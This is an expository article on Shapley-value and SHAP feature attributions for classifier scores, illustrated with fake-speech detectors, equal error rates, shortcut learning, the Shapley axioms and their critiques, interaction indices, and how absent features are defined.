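# Shapley-value explanations of classifier predictions, and their use on detectors and their hidden layers

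## Detectors, their scores and what it means to explain one

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and a detector is a classifier that picks out one target class, such as fake speech among recordings, phishing among emails or synthetic pictures among photographs. Most current detectors are neural networks. They output a score, a number that measures how strongly an input resembles one class rather than the other, and an operator turns the score into a decision by comparing it with a fixed threshold. The score comes without an explanation, and Shapley-value methods supply one kind. They divide the score among the parts of the input, such as stretches of a recording or words of an email, using a rule from cooperative game theory. The best known of these methods is SHAP, a framework and software package from 2017.

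### From a recording to a decision

Detectors of fake speech illustrate the steps well. Researchers call genuine human speech "bona fide" and use "spoofed" for speech that has been synthesised, converted from another voice or replayed. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. The detector receives about four seconds of sound as 64,600 numbers. A large network, pretrained on general speech, converts them into a sequence of vectors, one for each short frame of time. A smaller network then condenses the sequence into 160 numbers.

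The numbers a network computes between its input and its output are called hidden activations. Each comes from a hidden unit, and a stage of such units is a hidden layer. A unit typically computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network makes few errors on labelled examples. No engineer decides what a particular unit should represent, so the network's design does not show what the trained network responds to.

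The last layer converts the 160 numbers into two logits, one for each class. A logit can take any value. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, who tested a closely related detector, define its score as the difference between them:

*s* = logit(bona fide) − logit(spoofed)

A high score here means "probably genuine". Other detectors give high scores to the target class instead, so readers need to know a detector's direction to interpret the signs in an explanation. The usual conversion of a score *s* into a probability is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). For example, a bona fide logit of 3 and a logit of 1 for the other class give a score of 2 and a bona fide probability of 0.88.

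The conversion from score to probability is not linear. A rise in the score from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while a rise from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 0.982 to 0.998. An explanation that divides the logit difference can therefore give different shares from one that divides the probability. A probability of 0.88 also does not guarantee that the detector is right 88% of the time. *QBFF* (2026), a paper on a speech detector, notes that a system can separate the classes well and still have poorly calibrated scores.

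### Thresholds and the equal error rate

A threshold turns a score into a decision. Suppose a detector gives ten bona fide recordings the scores 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and ten spoofed ones −6, −5, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The operator accepts every recording that scores above the threshold. A spoofed recording above it is a false acceptance, and a bona fide recording below it is a false rejection.

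| Threshold | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1.25 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2.75 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. At a threshold of 1.25, both rates are 10%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, points out that every current detector will label some genuine speech as fake, whatever threshold its operator chooses.

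The EER is convenient for comparing detectors, but computing it requires the correct labels, which an operator does not have in advance. Suppose the same detector is run on recordings from a new source and all twenty scores drop by 3. The recordings keep the same order, so the EER is still 10%. But at the old threshold of 1.25, the detector now rejects six of the ten genuine recordings.

Zhou and Wang found this on real data. Their detector had an EER of 0.21% on test data from ASVspoof 2019, one of a series of public challenges that supply the field's standard datasets. On In-the-Wild, a collection that includes actual deepfakes of celebrities, the EER was a moderate 11.2%. But with the threshold carried over from the first dataset, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of the fakes. That threshold was 4.97, equivalent to a bona fide probability of about 99.3%.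 The challenge series now relies less on the EER. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) ranks detectors mainly by a cost that weights the two errors by their consequences and by how often attacks are likely to occur.

Zhou and Wang also prove that applying a strictly increasing transformation to the scores never changes the EER. The EER depends only on the order in which a detector ranks recordings, and it contains no information about which part of a recording determined its rank.

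### Why people ask for explanations

Courts are one source of demand for explanations. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) observes that most deepfake detectors return only "real" or "fake", without the justification that legal proceedings need. *GRIDEX* (2026), which proposes a system for explaining verdicts on synthetic speech, sets the stricter requirement that an examiner be able to trace each claim to a specific region of the spectrogram (a plot of the sound's frequencies over time) and check it there.

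The Daubert standard, which the US Supreme Court set in 1993, makes trial judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that a court cannot meaningfully assess an algorithm without knowing its design, training data and validation procedure. A proposed federal rule, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony even when no expert presents it. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee responsible sent the proposal back for revision and further study in June 2026. These standards concern the reliability of a method as a whole. Dividing up a detector's score for one disputed recording may help an examiner question that verdict, but it does not establish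 that the detector is reliable.

Developers worry instead that their own data is misleading. Training rewards a network for using any difference between the two classes, including differences that have nothing to do with forgery. Relying on such an accidental difference is called shortcut learning, and the best documented shortcut in speech is silence. Bona fide recordings in the 2019 ASVspoof data begin and end with longer silences than spoofed ones. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) recounts that a model using only the length of the opening silence performs well above chance.

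Rubio and colleagues measured how heavily a modern detector depends on these intervals. They put four seconds of noise in front of every test recording and checked how this changed a combined measure of both kinds of error. For a detector they had trained with a standard form of data augmentation, the measure rose from 0.004 to roughly 0.27. A second detector, whose training included recordings with trimmed silences, did not get worse. The trade-off was a higher error on the unaltered recordings, where the measure was already 0.203.

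An experiment of this kind can only test for a cue that somebody has already thought of, such as silence. Attribution might reveal the cue without that prior guess, and this was part of the motive when Ge, Patino and colleagues (2021) brought SHAP to the field in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Spoofing and Deepfake Detection*. They hoped to learn whether the weight that some detectors gave to non-speech intervals came from flaws in the database or from the detectors themselves, and why certain attacks were so hard to catch.

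King calls generalisation to speech-generation methods not seen in training the hardest problem in the field, and recent results support this. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) ran eight existing systems, without retraining, on English and Spanish speech from ten newer generators. The best had an EER of 28.98%. Three had EERs above 50%, worse than guessing, because they tended to rank fakes as more genuine than real speech. Strong white noise cut one detector's EER from 51.3% to 27.9%, but the benchmark lists processed copies of the synthetic clips only. The detector may therefore have been responding to the noise, and the EER doesn't show whether it was.

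If engineers knew what a score depended on, they could foresee some failures. Many current detectors respond to traces of neural audio codecs, networks that compress and reconstruct sound. King expects such codecs may come to carry ordinary internet calls, and a detector that depends on codec traces would then start to flag genuine callers.

### What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution gives each feature of an input a signed number, its share in the score. The analyst chooses the features, which may be pixels, words, frequency bands or stretches of time. In additive methods, the family to which Shapley values belong, the shares and a starting value sum to the score:

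*f*(*x*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ

Here *f*(*x*) is the score of input *x*, *φ*₀ is the score when no feature counts as present, and *φ*ᵢ is the share of feature *i*. For example, a recording might score 2.0 when *φ*₀ is −1.0. If the opening silence receives +2.5, the speech below 4 kHz +1.0 and the speech above 4 kHz −0.5, these shares and *φ*₀ add up to 2.0. Most of the increase towards "bona fide" then comes from the silence, which would give an examiner grounds to distrust the verdict.

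When the score is a weighted sum of the features, the division is easy. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online book on interpretability, defines each feature's contribution as its value times its weight, minus the average of that product over the data. This does not work for neural networks, because their features interact. For example, the effect of an opening silence may depend on the speech that follows it. Many different divisions then add up to the same total. The Shapley value selects one by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.

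Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change that would have led to a different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. Ideally, a counterfactual changes as little as possible, but they accept that several may be worth reporting because people can change only some facts about themselves. For the recording above, a counterfactual might be that the score would have fallen below the threshold if the opening silence had been half as long. Anyone can check this by halving the silence and running the detector again.

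An attribution does not depend on the threshold. A share of +2.5 for the silence also does not mean that removing the silence will lower the score by 2.5, because interacting features divide their joint effect between them. *Methods Overview* describes counterfactuals as very useful for justifying single predictions, since they report the model's raw output. It warns that SHAP is itself a kind of model on top of the model and may be less suitable where the stakes are high, which is a serious concern for forensic use.

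*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a procedure in which a researcher records one hidden layer's activations for many inputs and trains a second classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them. If a probe can predict which language a speaker used from a speech detector's activations, then the layer contains information about language, but the detector may not use it. Belinkov cites work in which researchers made a property useless for a model's task and probes could still recover it from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) investigates how much of the information in the hidden layers reaches the logits. An attribution is meant to give no share of the score to information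 that never affects it.

None of these describes the mechanism, meaning the steps of the computation, such as which units respond to silence and how later units combine those units' activations with evidence from the speech. King distinguishes explainability, which gives the reasons for a decision without necessarily looking inside the system, from interpretability, which does look inside. By this distinction, attribution to input features is a form of explainability. If two networks return the same score for every possible input, a method that uses only their outputs gives identical shares for both, however differently they compute.

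### One recording or a whole dataset

The shares for a single recording form a local explanation. A global explanation describes how a detector behaves across a dataset, and analysts often build one by averaging local shares. Positive and negative shares can cancel in the average. If silence receives +2 in one recording and −2 in another, its mean share is zero even though it affected both scores. Averaging the absolute values avoids this but no longer shows whether silence raised or lowered each score.

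A forensic examiner needs a local explanation, because silence can matter on average without having determined the detector's result for the disputed recording. Developers looking for shortcuts need global explanations, since even a striking explanation of one recording is weak evidence about how the detector handles thousands of others.

The usefulness of a Shapley explanation of a detector, local or global, depends on how it divides the score among features, and in particular on what score it assumes when a feature is absent. It also depends on whether the shares are faithful, meaning that they match what the network's computation depends on rather than just looking plausible to a person. It is less settled whether the same method can divide the score among hidden units instead of pieces of the input, and so bring attribution closer to an account of the mechanism.

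## The Shapley value and the case for using it

Cooperative game theory studies how a group of players can divide what they earn together. A game consists of the players and a value function *v*, which assigns to each subset *S* of the players, called a coalition, the amount *v*(*S*) that its members could earn without the others. The empty coalition earns nothing. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the earnings of the full group, and a player's share under this rule is the player's Shapley value.

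To explain a detector's score, an analyst treats the features of one input as the players. The value *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present, minus the score when none are. The analyst must also choose what replaces the absent features, and this choice can change every feature's share.

### The formula

A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the increase in value when the player joins, *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). This usually depends on who is already in the coalition. *The Shapley value*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of buyers who form a group to get a bulk discount. The first buyers may face large set-up costs, while latecomers benefit from the buyers who have already joined. If each buyer received their marginal contribution, buyers would do better by joining late.

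Shapley's rule removes this advantage by averaging over all the orders in which the players could join. With *n* players there are *n*! orders, and the share of player *i* is

*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

The sum runs over all orders, and *P* is the set of players who join before *i* in each one.

Many orders place the same coalition *S* ahead of player *i*. The members of *S* can arrive in |*S*|! different orders, where |*S*| is their number, and the players after *i* can arrive in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders. Grouping these together gives an equivalent formula that sums over the coalitions without *i*:

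*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

This version has 2^(*n*−1) terms. For 30 features that is more than 500 million, so software normally estimates the shares from a sample.

### Three cues in one recording

Suppose a detector gives high scores to speech that resembles spoofed speech. One recording contains three cues: very clean silence between the words (A), an artefact in the vowels (B) and missing high frequencies (C). An analyst obtains a score for every combination of cues; the scores used here are invented.

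| Cues present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The missing high frequencies have no effect alone, but they raise the score by 2 when the vowel artefact is present. The next table gives each cue's marginal contribution in all six orders.

| Joining order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
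| A, C, B | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 5, because each step begins at the score where the previous step ended, so the averages also add up to 5. The subset formula gives the same shares. For B, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty coalition, 1/6 for joining A, 1/6 for joining C and 1/3 for joining both. B's share is (1/3 × 1) + (1/6 × 1) + (1/6 × 3) + (1/3 × 3) = 2.

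Two simpler measures need far fewer scores than the Shapley value. The first is the score of each cue alone. The second, called leave-one-out, is how far the score falls when one cue is removed from the full recording.

| Cue | Alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The scores of the cues alone sum to only 3, because they omit the 2 points that B and C produce together. Leave-one-out scores sum to 7, because removing either B or C loses those 2 points, so they are counted twice. Leave-one-out can also miss an effect entirely. If either of two cues raises a score from 0 to 3 and having both adds nothing more, removing just one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both cues zero. Their Shapley values are 1.5 each. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares methods that remove features, attributes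 such failures to both measures putting all their weight on a single marginal contribution.

The Shapley value counts the joint effect of B and C once and gives each of them half, which hides the interaction. Suppose that in a second detector A always adds 2, B always adds 2 and C always adds 1. Its Shapley values are also 2, 2 and 1, so the shares alone cannot distinguish the two detectors. But restoring the high frequencies to the full recording lowers the first detector's score by 2 and the second's by 1. Once the vowels are repaired, restoring the high frequencies leaves the first detector's score unchanged and still lowers the second's by 1. In the first detector, B always contributes either 1 or 3, so an analyst would never observe B contributing its share of 2.

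### Why the axioms allow only one answer

Averaging over orders may seem like one reasonable recipe among many. The usual argument for it is a theorem of Shapley's, which proves that no other rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares.
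- Null player: a player who never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the values in one game are the sums of the values in two others, each player's share is the sum of the shares in those two.

The proof in *The Shapley value* breaks a game into unanimity games. In a unanimity game, a coalition earns a fixed amount if it contains every member of a certain team, and nothing otherwise. Players outside the team get zero by the null player axiom, team members get equal shares by symmetry, and efficiency fixes the total. These three axioms therefore determine the shares in every unanimity game. Any other game can be written as a sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, if negative amounts are allowed, so additivity determines the shares in that game too.

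The three-cue game has three such pieces: 2 points for A, 1 point for B, and 2 points for the team of B and C. A gets 2, B gets 1 plus half of the team's 2 points, and C gets the other half.

In 1985 H. Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without the additivity and null player axioms, using monotonicity instead. Monotonicity requires that if a game changes so that a player's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that player's share must not fall. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that Young's result needs only a weaker condition called marginality, under which a player's share depends solely on that player's own marginal contributions.

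Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, proves the theorem by moving through a chain of games in which one player's contributions stay the same from one game to the next. A similar argument works for the three cues:

1. Cue A adds 2 to every coalition. In a game where all three cues always add 2, symmetry and efficiency give each cue 2. A's contributions are identical in the two games, so by marginality its share in the original game is also 2.
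2. Cue C adds 2 if B is present and otherwise nothing. Its contributions are the same in a game that pays 2 points for having both B and C and nothing else. There A contributes nothing, as in a game where no coalition earns anything, so A gets zero. B and C are interchangeable and get 1 each. C's share in the original game is therefore 1.
3. Efficiency leaves 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 for B.

### Lundberg and Lee's theorem

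Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko used Shapley values to explain individual predictions in 2010. Their method replaces absent features with values sampled from the training data, which avoids retraining the model for every subset of features. It also computes only a sample of the marginal contributions.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP and a more general framework. They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right, the additive explanation model:

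*g*(*z*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁*z*₁ + *φ*₂*z*₂ + … + *φ*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is absent. Six earlier methods produce explanations of this form, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method and LIME, which fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input.

For the three cues, the Shapley values give *g* = 2*z*_A + 2*z*_B + *z*_C. This small model gives the correct score for the full recording (5), for A alone, and for B with C. Its score is 1 too high for B alone, C alone, A with B, and A with C.

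Lundberg and Lee require three properties of an explanation. Local accuracy means that *g* matches the original model on the actual input. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a share of zero. Consistency is Young's monotonicity applied to models. If developers retrain a detector and a feature now adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share must not fall. Their theorem states that, for a given way of handling absent features, only the Shapley values have all three properties. They conclude that any additive method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

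The theorem is wrong as published but easy to repair. A year earlier, in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), the same two researchers had assumed symmetry. In 2017 they dropped this assumption on the grounds that consistency implies it. Van Batenburg's *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample, a rule that fixes one joining order in advance and assigns every feature its marginal contribution in that order. This rule has all three properties but can treat interchangeable features differently. If two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, the first in the order gets 1 and the second gets 2.

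Van Batenburg also shows that the formula printed with the theorem can give shares that do not add up to the score. He then proves a corrected theorem that restores symmetry and uses the standard weights. Other papers also leave out symmetry. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), which extends the method to chains of models, derives uniqueness from efficiency, monotonicity and missingness, but shares computed from a fixed joining order also meet those conditions, so the conditions do not establish uniqueness. None of this changes the shares that analysts compute with the standard formula, but the case for the formula depends on symmetry.

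### From a theorem to a recommendation

Researchers often move directly from uniqueness to advice. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (2019), a paper on faster estimation, lists the desirable axioms, notes that only Shapley values satisfy them and gives this as the motivation for using them. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) describes the axioms as widely invoked for this purpose. The argument has four premises:

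1. An explanation of a score should consist of one number for each feature.
2. The players and the value function are the right ones for the question.
3. The numbers should satisfy the axioms.
4. Only the Shapley values satisfy the axioms.

Premise 4 is a theorem, once symmetry is on the list. The other three are judgements about what an explanation is for.

Premise 1 is doubtful when features interact. *Feature Importance* (2023), a critique from statistics, questions why anyone should expect importance to add up in that case. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from the philosophy of explanation. A beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations, and this beetle has both. People prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, because the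 temperature was necessary and neither mutation was. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking agrees with intuition, but a reader can't tell from the values that the temperature was necessary or that the mutations could substitute for each other.

The theorem does not support premise 2, because it holds for any players and any value function. Suppose a score of 6 appears only when all three cues are present. Each cue then gets 2. If the analyst treats the vowel artefact and the missing high frequencies as a single feature, the clean silence gets 3, although neither the detector nor the recording has changed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

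Premise 3 must be defended one axiom at a time. Efficiency separates the Shapley value from its closest alternatives. According to *Explaining by Removing*, scoring each feature alone, leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value (a player's marginal contribution averaged over all coalitions with equal weight) all satisfy symmetry, the null player axiom, additivity and marginality. The paper notes that whether efficiency is preferable may depend on the use. An examiner who must account for a whole score has a good reason to want it, but an engineer deciding which single cue to remove from the training data does not, and leave-one-out answers the engineer's question more directly.

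Symmetry is appropriate when nothing is known about how the features are related. If the process that removed the high frequencies also caused the vowel artefact, an analyst might allow only the orders in which C comes before B. The shares would then be 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C. Kumar and colleagues discuss a published method that puts causes before their effects, and object that its results are sensitive to how much the analyst knows about the causes. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) sets out in its appendix a theorem by Robert Weber, which shows that replacing symmetry with a monotonicity condition lets the analyst average over joining orders with any choice of probabilities.

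*Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* observes that monotonicity deters players from deliberately underperforming. This economic justification does not apply to detectors, because a vowel artefact has no incentives. Monotonicity is still desirable for them, because without it an artefact's share could fall even though the detector had come to respond more strongly to it in every context, which would mislead anyone comparing the old and new versions.

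Even if all four premises are granted, they do not establish that Shapley values are *the* right explanation, because the axioms leave out things a user might want, such as showing interactions or predicting the effect of a change. Sarpong and Commey take the more modest view that choosing a method amounts to choosing which axioms to keep.

### The dispute over additivity

Additivity is the most criticized of the axioms. Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games has no particular meaning when the players are features. They quote a game theory textbook in which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, other rules also satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. One such rule divides the total equally among all players who are not null players, which would give each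 of the three cues 5/3.

Kumar and colleagues concede that the equal division would be useless for a model that simply adds up its features, since every feature with any effect would get the same share. They accept that additivity seems necessary for such models. The Shapley values for these models match the easy division for weighted sums.

They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for models that multiply. If a model outputs the product of independent features that each average zero, its expected output is zero whenever any feature is absent. Every feature therefore gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. For example, feature values of 1, 2 and 10 give an output of 20, and each feature gets 6.67.

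Defenders can reply that sums of games are meaningful for many detectors. A speech detector's score is often the difference between two logits. If the value function is an expected score, additivity guarantees that the shares of this difference equal the shares of one logit minus the shares of the other. The same reasoning applies to an ensemble that averages the scores of several networks, and to an average over many background recordings that stand in for absent features. *The Shapley value* similarly describes additivity in games generally as desirable when the value is an expected payoff, but open to question when the combined game may lead to behaviour unrelated to behaviour in either separate game.

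Two mathematical results weaken the objection further. Young's theorem does not assume additivity, which instead follows from efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the original axioms need to apply only to games formed by adding and subtracting subgames of the one in question, not to unrelated games. For a detector, a subgame is the same recording with some of the cues permanently removed.

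These replies answer the charge that additivity is arbitrary. They do not change the result for the product model, but that result does not depend on additivity. When only the full group has value, all players are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency alone imply an equal division. That division is also defensible, because the expected output is zero if any one feature is missing. The product model is better evidence against premise 1, since a single number per feature cannot show that the features worked only in combination.

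### Interaction indices

One remedy is to report numbers for pairs of features as well. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, starts from the extra value that two features produce together:

Δᵢⱼ(*S*) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*S*)

The index is a weighted average of this quantity over all coalitions without *i* and *j*. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the formula as

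*φ*ᵢⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(*S*)

The index for B and C averages the extra value over two coalitions, each with a weight of 1/2. The extra value is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2 with no other cue present and 5 − 3 − 2 + 2 = 2 with A present, so the index is 2. The index is zero for A with B and for A with C. The second detector's cues never interact, so all three of its indices are zero. The index therefore distinguishes two detectors with identical Shapley values.

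A positive index means two features reinforce each other, and a negative one means they are partly redundant. The two cues that could raise a score to 3, either alone or together, have an index of 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3. An analyst who sees this number knows that removing only one of the cues will not lower the score.

The index is still an average, so an interaction that is positive in some contexts and negative in others can cancel out. Adding the index to the Shapley values also counts interactions twice. In the three-cue example, the Shapley values already include the joint effect of B and C, so the total comes to 7 instead of 5. A variant called the Shapley–Taylor index avoids this. Its version for pairs gives each feature only its effect alone (2, 1 and 0 for the three cues) and assigns 2 to the pair B–C, for a total of 5.

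Computation and presentation are harder problems. Forty features form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, too many for a person to read. Recent work has focused on reducing the number of model runs. ProxySHAP, the method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), first runs the model on a sample of coalitions and fits a regression model that takes less compute to the results. It used 2,048 model runs to explain an output of SigLIP-2, a large model that matches images with text. With the same number of runs, an exact calculation could handle only 11 features, which form 2,048 coalitions.

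*TN-SHAP-G* also fits a substitute for the original model. The substitute is a tensor network, which represents a huge table of values as a combination of small ones. This structure lets the method calculate an interaction index exactly for the substitute from a limited number of points on a curve. The index's accuracy for the original model depends on how well the substitute matches that model.

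### Advantages that do not depend on uniqueness

Analysts can have good reasons to use Shapley values without believing they are the only correct explanation. The most practical reason is that the shares add up to the score. If an examiner's report lists the five largest shares, a reader can subtract them from the total to see how much of the score the list leaves out. Leave-one-out values and the scores of each cue on its own don't allow this check.

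The shares also have signs, so they separate evidence that raised a score from evidence that lowered it. A sign describes an effect relative to the starting value but does not predict what a further change would do. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single-feature model, *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)². The feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 0. At *x* = 1 the output is 2 and the feature's share is +2, but 2 is the model's highest possible output, so raising *x* further would lower the output.

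All shares are in the unit of the score, so an analyst can compare features as different as the length of a silence and the energy in a frequency band. Some statisticians doubt that the unit means much. *Feature Importance* asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the criticism that the magnitudes do not correspond to any tangible property. Both works mainly concern a variable's importance for predicting an outcome across a population. The unit is easier to interpret for a single score that is a difference between logits. A share of 2 then multiplies the detector's odds of "spoofed" against "bona fide" by e², or about 7.4. The shares of 2, 2 and 1 together multiply them by about 148. Neither a cue's share nor its factor predicts the effect of removing that cue.

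Finally, the calculation needs only the scores of coalitions, so it works for any model that an analyst can run. A laboratory could take two detectors with different designs, divide each one's score for the same recording among the same stretches of time, and see whether both respond to the silence. The shares describe a detector well if it mostly adds up its evidence, but they reveal much less about one that responds only to combinations of cues.

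## What counts as an absent feature

Before computing a Shapley value, an analyst has to choose what "absent" will mean, because a neural network cannot leave part of its input blank. The speech detector that takes in 64,600 numbers needs a number in every position, and it processes any replacement values as ordinary input. A run of zeros, for example, is silence. Some networks accept recordings of any length, but cutting out a piece joins the sounds on either side, so the network scores a new recording.

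The uniqueness theorem takes the definition of an absent feature as given. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) listed methods that all use the Shapley value but treat absence differently. They argued that these methods give such different results that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless. That is too harsh on the theorem, but it is a fair criticism of anyone who cites it to defend one particular set of shares.

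### Four definitions

Let *f*_S be the score when only the features in coalition S count as present, and let R be the remaining features. Four definitions of *f*_S are common:

- Retraining: *f*_S = *h*_S(*x*_S), where *h*_S is a new model trained on the features in S alone.
- Fixed baseline: *f*_S = *f*(*x*_S, *b*_R), where *b* is a single reference input that supplies the absent features.
- Interventional expectation, also called marginal: *f*_S = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_R)], the average score when the absent features come from randomly chosen inputs, whatever the present features are.
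- Conditional expectation, also called observational: *f*_S = E[*f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S], the average score over inputs that share the present features' values.

Retraining the model on each subset of features avoids the problem of blank inputs, but ten features require 1,024 models. The resulting Shapley values also describe what a training procedure can learn from each feature rather than how the detector in use behaves.

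A fixed baseline needs only one run of the detector for each coalition, but it is hard to choose. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that a baseline of zeros can mislead because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. If a model codes one sex as 0 and the other as 1, sex can never receive a share for people coded 0. Swapping the codes makes this true of the other sex instead.

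The interventional expectation replaces the single baseline with a background set, a sample of inputs whose values replace those of the absent features in turn. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* shows that the resulting shares equal the average of the shares computed with each background input as the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they assume that the features are independent, which makes it equal to the interventional expectation. If the model is also linear, a single baseline made of the feature averages gives the same result. Features in real data are rarely independent, so the definition and the usual computation can give different shares.

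### Two features that always match

A small example shows how much they can differ. A model has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are always equal and are each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The model's output is *f*(*x*) = *x*₁, so it doesn't depend on *x*₂. The input to explain is (1, 1), which has a score of 1.

| Features present | none | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional score | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
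| Conditional score | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only where *x*₂ alone is present. The interventional calculation draws *x*₁ at random, which gives an average of 0.5. The conditional calculation uses only inputs with *x*₂ = 1, and *x*₁ is also 1 in all of them.

Each feature's share is its average contribution over the two joining orders. The interventional shares are ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 for *x*₁ and ½(0 + 0) = 0 for *x*₂. The conditional shares are ½(0.5 + 0) = 0.25 for each. A fixed baseline of (0, 0) gives *x*₁ a share of 1 and *x*₂ a share of 0. A baseline of (1, 1) gives both features a share of 0 because it is identical to the input.

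The interventional shares measure how the output responds to setting one input while the others vary as usual. Setting *x*₂ does not change the output, so its share is zero. The conditional shares measure how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output. Learning that *x*₂ is 1 reveals that the output is 1, as does learning that *x*₁ is 1, so the two features split the credit.

### The case for intervening

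Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue that the conditional choice is a mistake. They treat the model as a physical system whose inputs cause its output. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, setting a variable is different from observing its value, because setting it breaks its links to whatever normally determines it. So although observing *x*₂ = 1 is evidence about *x*₁, setting the model's second input to 1 doesn't change the first input.

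This argument does not depend on what causes the features in the outside world. An applicant's income may depend on age, but an analyst can still change the income field without changing the age field. The calculation only requires that the inputs cause the output. On this view, SHAP's approximation was right and its definition was wrong, so efforts to improve the software by estimating the conditional expectation are misguided.

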